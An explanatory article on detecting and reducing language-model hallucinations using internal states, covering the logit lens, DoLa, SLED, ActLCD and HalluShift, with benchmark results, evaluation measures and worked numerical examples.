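# Detecting hallucination from a language model's internal states, in text and in code

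## What is a hallucination, and what can be read inside a model that produces one?

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true, so it can be fluent and false. Researchers call such output a hallucination, and also use the word for output that a supplied document does not support. Early language models often produced obvious nonsense, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. A current model's errors are as well formed as its correct answers, so a reader cannot identify them by style.

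Hallucination detection is the attempt to identify hallucinations automatically. One family of methods does this using the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Researchers developed these methods mainly on prose. Generated code raises its own problems, such as when a model recommends a software package that may not exist.

### False, or merely unsupported

A model can be wrong about the world. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, it says the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, when it is Riyadh. A model can also depart from a document the user supplied. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 has the correct year but still fails, because the task was to answer from the passage.

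The document-based sense is the older one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Work on summarisation then extended it to any span that the input document does not support, even a true one. Such a span can contradict the document, which is usually called an "intrinsic" hallucination, or add to it, which is usually called "extrinsic". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with summaries of an article on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of the first Ebola vaccine. One summary says the agency rejected the vaccine, and another adds that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine. Hajji and colleagues instead reserve "extrinsic" for output without grounding in the training data, so two figures under that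 label may measure different things.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the split between unsupported and false into symbols. Let $R$ be the reference answers that come with a question, break the model's answer into single claims $c$, and write $R \models c$ when the reference gives enough evidence for a claim. Each rule below returns 1 for a hallucination:

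$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{some } c \text{ has } R \not\models c]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{some } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}]$$

The faithfulness rule and the factual rule agree on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer that contradicts the reference, and a correct answer with a false detail added. When a correct answer includes a true detail that the short reference omits, only the faithfulness rule classifies it as a hallucination.

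A detector for one kind of error may not catch the other. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. Hajji and colleagues found that it worked better than the other methods they tried on questions about Wikipedia facts and about things that do not exist, since a model that lacks the fact tends to guess differently each time. It failed on passages that contradict themselves. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct its AUROC was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, while a score based on the model's attention to the passage reached 0.72. Hajji and colleagues attribute the failure to the model giving similar answers every time to contradictory input, which left no variation to measure.

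Detectors that learn from examples show a similar gap. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on internal vectors of Llama-2-7B. After training on news summaries, it was right on 74% of summaries but only 53% of items in HaluEval, the set they used for factual errors. After training on HaluEval, it was right on 76% of HaluEval items and 52% of summaries, where guessing would get 50%. The two sets also differ in length and subject, so the kind of error may not explain the whole drop.

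### From a token to a prediction

These vectors come from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The account here follows *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which explains how transformers work to people outside the field.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. In each layer, attention lets a token's position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, but not later ones. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector, so the vector is a running total, called the "residual stream". The hidden state $h^{(j)}$ is this total for one token after layer $j$, so a model with 32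 layers produces 32 hidden states per token.

After the last layer, number $N$, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This vocabulary projection yields one number per token, the token's logit. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. With only three tokens to choose from and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, write $\phi$ for the projection, which gives the probability of the next token $x_t$ as

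$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h^{(N)})\big)_{x_t}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Reading a layer before the end

Normally the projection applies only to the final hidden state. Early exit applies it to a hidden state from some earlier layer $j$:

$$q_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h^{(j)})\big)_{x_t}$$

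The result is a full set of probabilities, as if the model had stopped at that layer. This works because every layer writes into the same running vector, which changes gradually from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers call the method the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found that GPT-2's layer-by-layer predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the pattern one might hope to see with a question about the capital of Washington State, where "Seattle" is a likely token at every layer and the correct "Olympia" gains probability only in the later layers.

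The reliability of such a reading depends on the layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied next-token predictions on Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions. Predictions of function words and punctuation settled in earlier layers than those of nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question was several tokens long, the first token needed the most layers, which is consistent with the idea that factual information appears in later layers.

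Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens instead of the plain projection. It learns a separate correction for each layer before projecting, because middle layers may encode information in a different form from the one the output matrix is trained to decode. Without a correction, the readings can be poor. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain early-exit predictions with the final output in two recent open models. The top tokens matched less than half the time before layer 35 of 36 in SmolLM3-3B and before layer 30 of 32 in OLMo3-7B. Late changes of prediction are therefore ordinary in these models and are not by themselves a sign of error. Lincroft and colleagues caution that a token's appearance in a middle layer does not prove that later layers use it.

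### What each method needs to see

Internal-state methods use one or more of the signals in the first three rows of this table. Token probabilities are a borderline case, because a model's operator can share them without exposing anything else.

| Signal | Contents | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | One vector per token and layer | The model's weights, and a machine to run them on |
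| Attention weights | How strongly each position draws on each earlier one, for every attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) | The same |
| Intermediate predictions | Early-exit probabilities from a chosen layer | Hidden states and the vocabulary projection |
| Token probabilities | The final distribution, or its top few entries | The weights, or a hosted service that returns probabilities |
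| Text | The answer, or several sampled answers | Any user's access |

Hajji and colleagues tested only open models because only the maker of a closed commercial model can compute its hidden states, attention weights or early exits.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so every new token comes with 1,024 separate patterns of attention over the preceding text. Most methods reduce these patterns to a few numbers. A simple one is the average attention that a new token gives to the user's input. Hajji and colleagues reason that when this average is low, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training rather than on the input.

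Some detection methods use only text. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses and has a language model judge whether they support a given sentence of the original. Retrieval methods check the claims against a database or the web. These methods work on any model, but they need extra computation. Hajji and colleagues sampled ten extra answers per question for their sampling methods, and they reported that attention scores, which need only a single pass, take an order of magnitude less compute. Sampling also can't distinguish knowledge from an error that the model repeats every time. Internal-state methods rest on the hope that the model's internal vectors differ between the two even when the sampled texts agree.

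### Scoring an answer or changing it

A detector scores an answer without changing its text, so somebody still has to decide what to do about a high score. A decoding method acts earlier, by changing how each token is chosen, and produces a different text without a score.

DoLa is a decoding method, and Chuang and colleagues present it as one, although it often appears in lists of hallucination detectors. It contrasts the final layer's prediction with an early-exit prediction from a lower layer and uses the result to pick the next token. Decoding methods and detectors need different evidence. A decoding method succeeds if more of the model's answers are true, which benchmark accuracy measures without identifying the answers that are still false. A detector can be very good at ranking true answers above false ones while the model keeps making the same mistakes. The gap between the two layers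 could also be turned into a warning score, which would be a detector, but DoLa's results would not show that the score works.

### Test sets and measures

Four datasets recur in this research. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions, and TriviaQA asks for short facts. Wang and colleagues describe HaluEval as containing 5,000 user queries with ChatGPT's responses and 30,000 further examples from question answering, dialogue and summarisation. RAGTruth covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that RAGTruth's annotations mark hallucinations word by word. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA test answers against facts about the world, RAGTruth tests them against source documents, and HaluEval includes both kinds of test.

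The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination higher than a random correct answer. If a detector scores two hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct answers at 0.6 and 0.2, there are four pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. The hallucination has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

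AUROC does not depend on any cut-off, but a working system needs one. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector catches one of the two hallucinations and flags one of the two correct answers. Its false positive rate, the share of correct outputs it flags, is therefore 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 catches both hallucinations at the same false positive rate.

The rate also depends on who judges the answers and by what rule. Valjakka and colleagues had one language model, GPT-5.4, label 300 answers from another, Mistral-7B. A human annotator had judged 147 of those answers free of hallucination. When given an instruction similar to the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147, a false positive rate of 98%. When told to judge factual correctness instead, it flagged 40, or 27%. Researchers often grade detectors against automatic labels like these, so changing the rule can change a detector's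 result even if the detector stays the same.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common hallucinations are. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. In the example, an alarm threshold of 0.3 flags three answers, two of which are hallucinations, so precision is 0.67 at full recall. If there were instead ten correct answers at 0.6 and ten at 0.2, with the same two hallucinations, AUROC would still be 0.75, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs would be unchanged. But the same threshold would flag twelve answers to catch the two hallucinations, and precision would drop to 0.17.

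Random guessing gives a PR-AUC of about the share of hallucinations in the data, so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without knowing that share. In Valjakka and colleagues' hand-labelled answers, the share was 30.3% for TriviaQA, 30.6% for TruthfulQA and 72.3% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A PR-AUC of 0.70 would be more than twice the guessing level on TriviaQA but slightly below it on HotpotQA. The share also varies by model. Across the three datasets combined, it was 38.0% for Gemma-2-9B and 51.0% for Mistral-7B.

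## How does DoLa contrast a model's layers, and does it make answers more factual?

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, favours the candidate token whose probability grows most between an earlier layer and the last one. It is based on the hypothesis that late layers contribute more to a true answer than to one that only sounds right. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) count DoLa among the most influential attempts to correct a model with early-exit predictions, but their tests on newer models mostly found no benefit.

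### From two models to one

Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, had already used the idea of subtracting one prediction from another. It runs a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" model on the same text and, for each token, subtracts the amateur's log probability from the expert's. A token scores near zero if both models give it a high probability, and scores high if only the expert does. Li and colleagues aimed to produce fluent and coherent text rather than to improve factual accuracy.

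Chuang and colleagues tried this subtraction on factual questions and reasoning with LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Using LLaMA-7B as the amateur lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 51.2% to 44.0%. They suggest that the 7B model can reason to some extent, so subtracting its predictions removes some of the larger model's reasoning. Smaller amateurs lowered accuracy less in some cases, but most still did not beat ordinary decoding.

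Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's predictions from a large model's. DoLa replaces the small model's prediction with one from an earlier layer of the large model (an early exit), so a single pass through one model produces both predictions.

### Choosing one token

To choose DoLa's candidate layers, Chuang and colleagues divide a model's layers into two to four consecutive ranges, called buckets. They use the even-numbered layers of one bucket, which they pick by testing each bucket on held-out questions. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the buckets are layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the word embedding. At each generation step, every candidate layer $j$ gives an early-exit distribution $q_j$ over the whole vocabulary.

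The next step measures how far each of these distributions lies from the final one, $q_N$. DoLa uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m = (q_N + q_j)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_N(x)\log\frac{q_N(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_j(x)\log\frac{q_j(x)}{m(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when they share no tokens. DoLa uses the candidate with the largest divergence as the premature layer, $M$. The reasoning is that a model is more likely to have added factual knowledge after a layer if its prediction changes a lot after that layer.

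DoLa then replaces the final layer's scores with the layer contrast:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge 0.1 \cdot \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A softmax turns these scores back into probabilities. Because the scores are logarithms of ratios, the softmax divides each remaining token's ratio by the sum of these ratios.

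Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State, and its layers give these invented probabilities:

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | DoLa's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.90 |
| A nonsense token | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0 |

If all other tokens are grouped as one, the divergence between the two layers is about 0.12. A later candidate layer that gave Seattle 0.46 and Olympia 0.36 would have a divergence of only about 0.001, so DoLa would contrast the final layer with the earlier one. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would answer Seattle, while DoLa answers Olympia, whose probability grew eightfold between the two layers.

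Without the condition on $q_N$, known as the plausibility rule, the nonsense token would get 92% of the probability, because tiny probabilities fluctuate between layers and this one rose a hundredfold from almost nothing. The rule excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which puts the cutoff at 0.045 here. The example assumes that every token outside the table also falls below the cutoff. The rule also protects easy words. If a model gives the word "of" a probability of 0.99 in both layers, its ratio is 1, and a rare token with a rising probability could beat it. With the rule, "of" is the only choice, because no other token reaches the cutoff of 0.099.

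This calculation does not measure whether an answer is true, so a false answer whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.40 would win in the same way. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation that a model learned in training.

Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes repeated whole sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. They therefore added a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty helped DoLa but hurt ordinary decoding on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning.

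### Why names and dates settle late

DoLa chooses the premature layer separately for each token because some words take more layers to predict than others. Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. When the model produced "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the early-exit predictions from the highest layers still differed strongly from the final prediction. The difference became very small from the middle layers onward for "was", "the" and "in", and for phrases already in the question, such as "Nobel Prize".

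A likely reason is that grammar and nearby text are enough to predict a function word or a copied phrase, while predicting a name requires a fact stored in the model's weights. Gupta and colleagues found that function words settle in earlier layers than nouns, which fits this account.

Chuang and colleagues also ran LLaMA-7B over 3,250 examples of text with labelled names of people, places and organisations. For each token, they recorded which even-numbered layer's next-token prediction diverged most from the last layer's. That layer was layer 0 in 76% of cases when the next token was not part of a name, but in 36% when it was. For parts of names, it was one of layers 16 to 30 in 59% of cases. The measurement is somewhat noisy because the model was reading human text and may have expected a name where the writer used an ordinary word.

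A late change means that the model is still settling on a name, but that name may be wrong. The experiment did not compare correct names with incorrect ones.

The best bucket of layers depends on the task. On held-out questions, the higher layers worked best for TruthfulQA, where the answers are short and nearly every word matters, while the lower layers worked best for reasoning and long passages. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the many words in a long passage that carry no factual information and gain nothing from a contrast with a high layer.

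The benefit of choosing a new layer for each token is less clear. On TruthfulQA, always contrasting LLaMA-7B's final layer with layer 30, near the end of the model, worked better than choosing dynamically. But on GSM8K, the best fixed layer was layer 10 for one sample of problems and layer 2 for another, so a fixed layer needs careful tuning. On factual completions of news articles, choosing layers at random lowered LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 61.1% with ordinary decoding to 53.8%. Random choice raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 58.3% to 60.0%, but DoLa raised it further, to 62.0%.

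### The original results

The first results come from 2023 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Chuang and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA with three multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the one best answer scores highest. MC2 converts the scores of all listed answers into shares that sum to one, then adds up the shares of the true answers. MC3 measures how well the true answers rank above the false ones. In a separate test, the models wrote their own answers, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each one was truthful and informative.

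| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Truthful and informative | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

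*Scores in per cent, with ordinary decoding on the left of each arrow and DoLa on the right.*

Much of the larger models' gain in truthful and informative answers came from answering more often. The reply "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-65B gave that reply to 19.1% of questions under ordinary decoding and to 4.8% with DoLa. Its share of informative answers rose from 84.5% to 94.7%, but its share of truthful ones rose only from 50.2% to 54.3%. For LLaMA-33B, refusals dropped from 38.1% to 8.2%, and the truthful share fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, LLaMA-33B declined to comment under ordinary decoding, and with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide. The two smaller models became more truthful, by about ten points each.

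DoLa also raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 1 to 4 points for all four models. It did not help GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model with 335 million parameters, and roughly halved its accuracy on factual completions of news articles. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the layers of such a small model differ too little in the knowledge they contain.

### Why MC2 jumped and MC1 did not

For the three models larger than 7B, the changes in MC1 are too small to interpret. They were 0.6, −1.2 and 0.3 points, and a score near 30% on TruthfulQA's 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But MC2 rose by between 13 and 22 points on the same models. Chuang and colleagues describe MC1 as a winner-takes-all score that fluctuates more than MC2 and MC3, which average over all the answers.

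Another explanation is how Chuang and colleagues computed the scores. In a multiple-choice test the model writes nothing, and each answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. They left out the final softmax on this test alone because the results were better without it. With the softmax restored, LLaMA-7B's MC2 was 52.2 instead of 63.8, so half of the gain disappeared. MC1 hardly changed, at 31.9 instead of 32.2.

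Without the softmax, the token scores are no longer log probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues found that they were positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total. Suppose a true answer has 12 tokens, a false one has 8, and each token scores 0.5. The totals are 6 and 4, and the longer answer gets 88% of the weight in MC2. With log probabilities of −0.5 per token, the totals would be −6 and −4, and the longer answer would get 12%. The true answer is often the longest in TruthfulQA, so a bias toward length looks like an improvement in truthfulness. Da Silva and colleagues produced a similar rise without contrasting layers, by adding a constant to the final layer's raw scores and skipping the softmax.

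The plausibility rule may also favour MC2 over MC1. A fixed answer may contain tokens that the rule excludes, and scoring those tokens at minus infinity would make the answer impossible, so Chuang and colleagues scored them at −1000 instead. Ordinary tokens contribute only a few points each, so a single excluded token outweighs the rest of the answer, and the ranking depends mostly on how many excluded tokens each answer contains. The answer with the fewest takes almost all the weight in MC2, which makes the score nearly all-or-nothing on each question. MC2 is high if any of several true answers takes that weight, while MC1 counts only one answer as correct.

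The available evidence does not support the penalty on excluded tokens as the main cause of the gain. When Da Silva and colleagues restored the softmax and switched off the rule that excludes tokens, LLaMA-7B scored 0.32 on MC1, 0.52 on MC2 and 0.28 on MC3, almost exactly matching Chuang and colleagues' own results with the softmax. With the rule at its standard setting of 0.1, the scores fell to 0.25, 0.44 and 0.19, close to those of ordinary decoding. If the penalty had produced the gain, removing the rule should have lowered the scores. The penalty may still have contributed to the extra gain from skipping the softmax, which this experiment did not test.

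### Multiple-choice retests on newer models

Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from Llama, Pythia, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo with the softmax in place. They tried four ranges of layers and six settings of the plausibility rule, and reported the best combination for each model. On TruthfulQA, only the original LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B improved substantially. Llama 3's scores did not change at either 8B or 70B, and MC2 for Qwen 2 72B dropped from 0.63 to 0.46.

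A later retest seems to contradict them. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, followed DoLa's original evaluation protocol and found clear gains on newer models. Both groups also used the news part of FACTOR, a benchmark in which a model picks the factually correct continuation of a text from several options. Of the newer models, both groups tested Mistral-7B v0.1, and the first group's Llama 3 8B is closely related to the second group's Llama 3.1 8B.

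| Model | Tested by | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Da Silva and colleagues | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Sakai and colleagues | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 | 75.9 → 75.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Da Silva and colleagues | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sakai and colleagues | 31.6 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 57.4 | 75.6 → 75.9 |

*Scores in per cent, with ordinary decoding on the left of each arrow and DoLa on the right.*

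The starting scores and the FACTOR News results agree closely. The results differ only on TruthfulQA, the one test on which Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax. If following their protocol included leaving it out, the length bias could explain the difference.

Sakai and colleagues also proposed three other rules for choosing the premature layer, based on the model's attention patterns. One picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, another picks the layer with the most scattered attention, and the third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. On the original LLaMA-7B, choosing the layer with the most concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8. On Mistral-7B, DoLa's rule and the three new ones all scored 56.3 or 56.4, even though some chose from the lower half of the layers and others from the upper half. Llama 3.1 8B showed the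 same pattern.

We would expect this if the early layers of these models carried almost no information about the next token. Suppose an early layer spreads its probability evenly over Mistral's 32,000 tokens. Dividing by $q_M$ then adds the same constant, $\log 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$, to every token's log probability. The softmax cancels this constant and leaves the model's ordinary prediction, which would explain the null result of Da Silva and colleagues. Without the softmax, each token adds an extra 10.4 to an answer's score, so longer answers gain more, whichever layer is used for the contrast. This explanation is an inference, and rescoring Sakai and colleagues' models with and without the softmax would test it.

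Other evidence suggests that early layers offer little to contrast with. Da Silva and colleagues followed the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers through the layers of several models. Both stayed low at first and then rose sharply at the same layer, so the earlier layers could not help separate them. OLMo already showed this pattern after 100 billion tokens of training. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa often picks the earliest layer available to it, and that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the resulting contrast was too weak to correct false answers from greedy decoding. It proposes building the amateur by skipping eight middle layers and running the rest, because the last layers sharpen a prediction and an early exit skips them.

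The encyclopedia part of FACTOR gives stronger evidence for DoLa. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.9% to 67.4% and Mistral-7B's from 60.6% to 64.6%. Chuang and colleagues had kept the softmax on this benchmark, so the problem with TruthfulQA scoring should not apply if the retest did the same. But DoLa lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 52.4% to 40.4% on the encyclopedia questions and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news.

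### What SLED and ActLCD change

After applying the plausibility rule, DoLa ranks the remaining tokens only by how much their probability grew between layers, not by their final-layer probability. Self-Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) instead keeps the final logits and adjusts them. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) says that SLED compares the final logits with those of earlier layers to estimate knowledge that the output doesn't fully reflect. It then moves the final logits toward that estimate with a step that approximates gradient descent. One setting, the evolution rate, controls the size of the step, and another limits how many of the top tokens are compared.

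SLED's step size, called the evolution rate, needs to be chosen carefully. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, tuned SLED on GSM8K for five newer models. Llama 3.1 8B solved about 56% of the problems at a rate of 1 or 2, but only about 37% at a rate of 3.

Zhang and colleagues' method, ActLCD, keeps DoLa's contrast but changes when to use it. They argue that contrasting at every token interferes with easy steps. In one maths problem, greedy decoding began by correctly restating how many toys a dog shelter needed, while DoLa made an error in its second sentence and based the rest of its solution on it. ActLCD adds a small network that uses hidden states and logits from several layers to switch the contrast on or off before each token. When the contrast is off, the model uses its ordinary final prediction.

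To train this network, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answers, had it mark the false parts of model outputs, and turned these marks into a label for every token. The network first learns to imitate the labels, then is refined by reinforcement learning with a reward computed over the whole sequence. It earns 1 point for switching the contrast on at a false token and 2 for leaving it off at a correct one. It loses 1 point for an unnecessary contrast and 5 for missing a false token, so it learns to switch the contrast on in uncertain cases. With these rewards, it switched the contrast on for 91% of the tokens labeled as needing it, compared with 61% under a default setting.

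The labels mark where a model went wrong, not where the contrast would have corrected it, so the network is in effect a token-level hallucination detector that triggers DoLa. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler trigger, applying the contrast only where the model's confidence was above a threshold. Four of the five models then did worse on StrategyQA than with greedy decoding, at every threshold tested.

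### Results on written answers

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods mainly on text that the models wrote themselves, which avoids the problem of scoring fixed answers. At least four of the five general-purpose models they tested had been trained as chat assistants or to follow instructions. Each cell in the table below shows the TruthfulQA score for truthful and informative answers on the left and GSM8K accuracy on the right. GPT-4o-mini judged the TruthfulQA answers.

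| Model | Greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 / 56.0 | 40.8 / 56.2 | 27.5 / 56.7 | 44.7 / 63.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56.1 / 60.1 | 48.4 / 57.0 | 41.9 / 61.0 | 57.4 / 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 37.9 / 53.2 | 51.8 / 51.1 | 38.0 / 53.5 | 57.7 / 59.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.1 / 82.1 | 41.8 / 81.2 | 29.4 / 82.9 | 43.4 / 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 / 70.4 | 44.7 / 66.2 | 39.8 / 69.0 | 50.5 / 70.8 |

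On TruthfulQA, DoLa did better than its null results in multiple choice would suggest. The combined score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so part of the gain again comes from fewer empty replies. For Llama 3.1, informative answers rose from 67% to 87%, while truthful ones rose from 42% to 47%. Truthfulness itself improved by more than 7 points for Mistral and Gemma 2, but barely changed for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and fell by 5 points for GLM-4. These results make it unlikely that DoLa has no effect on newer models, although they depend on a single automatic judge.

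DoLa had earlier improved reasoning, but in these tests it lowered accuracy on GSM8K for four of the five models and on StrategyQA for three. On LongFact, which asks for detailed responses to factual prompts, DoLa changed the share of correct facts by less than one percentage point in either direction, though the sample had only 120 prompts.

SLED's effects were mostly small. It raised GSM8K accuracy by less than one point on four models, with settings tuned on that same benchmark. The reported loss on DeepSeek-V2-Lite may come from the choice of setting, because another setting in the same search scored 70.4%, matching greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, SLED lowered GLM-4's score by 14 points, mainly because more of the model's answers were uninformative.

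ActLCD had the best TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores on all five models. It also raised StrategyQA accuracy on every model, from 67.8% to 75.3% for Llama 3.1 but only from 73.5% to 73.8% for Mistral. On LongFact, it improved a combined measure of accuracy and detail for four models and lowered it for GLM-4. The team that designed ActLCD reported these figures. Unlike DoLa and SLED, ActLCD was trained on labelled errors, and its labelling prompts cover TruthfulQA, GSM8K and StrategyQA. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of training on similar questions, and ActLCD might lose some of its lead on unfamiliar material.

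### The cost in time

DoLa needs no second pass through the model, but it requires an extra projection onto the whole vocabulary for every candidate layer. Chuang and colleagues measured 1% to 8% more time per token on the four LLaMA models, and at most about 1% more memory. Sakai and colleagues later found that DoLa took 24% longer than ordinary decoding on LLaMA-7B. Zhang and colleagues, using a standard software library, measured increases ranging from 2% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 56% on GLM-4. Larger vocabularies in newer models probably account for some of the higher figures. ActLCD's switching network added another 3% to 5% to DoLa's time.

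## Can disagreement between layers flag a false answer?

The difference between two layers' predictions, which DoLa uses to choose the next token, can also be used to score a finished answer for signs that it is false. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested this score on Llama-3.3-70B and reported an AUROC of 0.55 on TruthfulQA, 0.50 on RAGTruth and 0.62 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. The first two results are close to guessing. More successful detectors use a classifier trained to recognise false answers from many measurements of how hidden states change from layer to layer.

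### How far a vector turns

*HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector of the same name that compares the hidden state after each layer with the one two layers later. The researchers expected false answers to disturb how information passes through the whole stack of layers, so the detector does not depend on picking one informative layer.

It measures the change in two ways. One is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

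$$C = \frac{h^{(\ell)} \cdot h^{(\ell+2)}}{\lVert h^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert h^{(\ell+2)} \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so $1 - C$ can serve as a cosine shift. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a token's vector after layer 20 is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the vector after layer 22 is (5, 0), also of length 5, the dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. The similarity is 15/25 = 0.6 and the shift is 0.4. Other outcomes at layer 22 would give these values:

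| Vector after layer 22 | Cosine shift | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 0 | 5.00 |
| (4, 3) | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| (5, 0) | 0.40 | 4.47 |
| (−1.4, 4.8) | 0.40 | 4.47 |

The vector in the top row doubled in length but kept its direction, so its shift is zero. The vectors in the bottom two rows turned in opposite directions, yet both measurements are identical.

HalluShift's other measurement is the Wasserstein distance. HalluShift first applies a softmax to the entries of each hidden-state vector, which turns the vector into a probability distribution. The distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Because the softmax doesn't run over the vocabulary, HalluShift, unlike DoLa, never computes which word a middle layer would predict.

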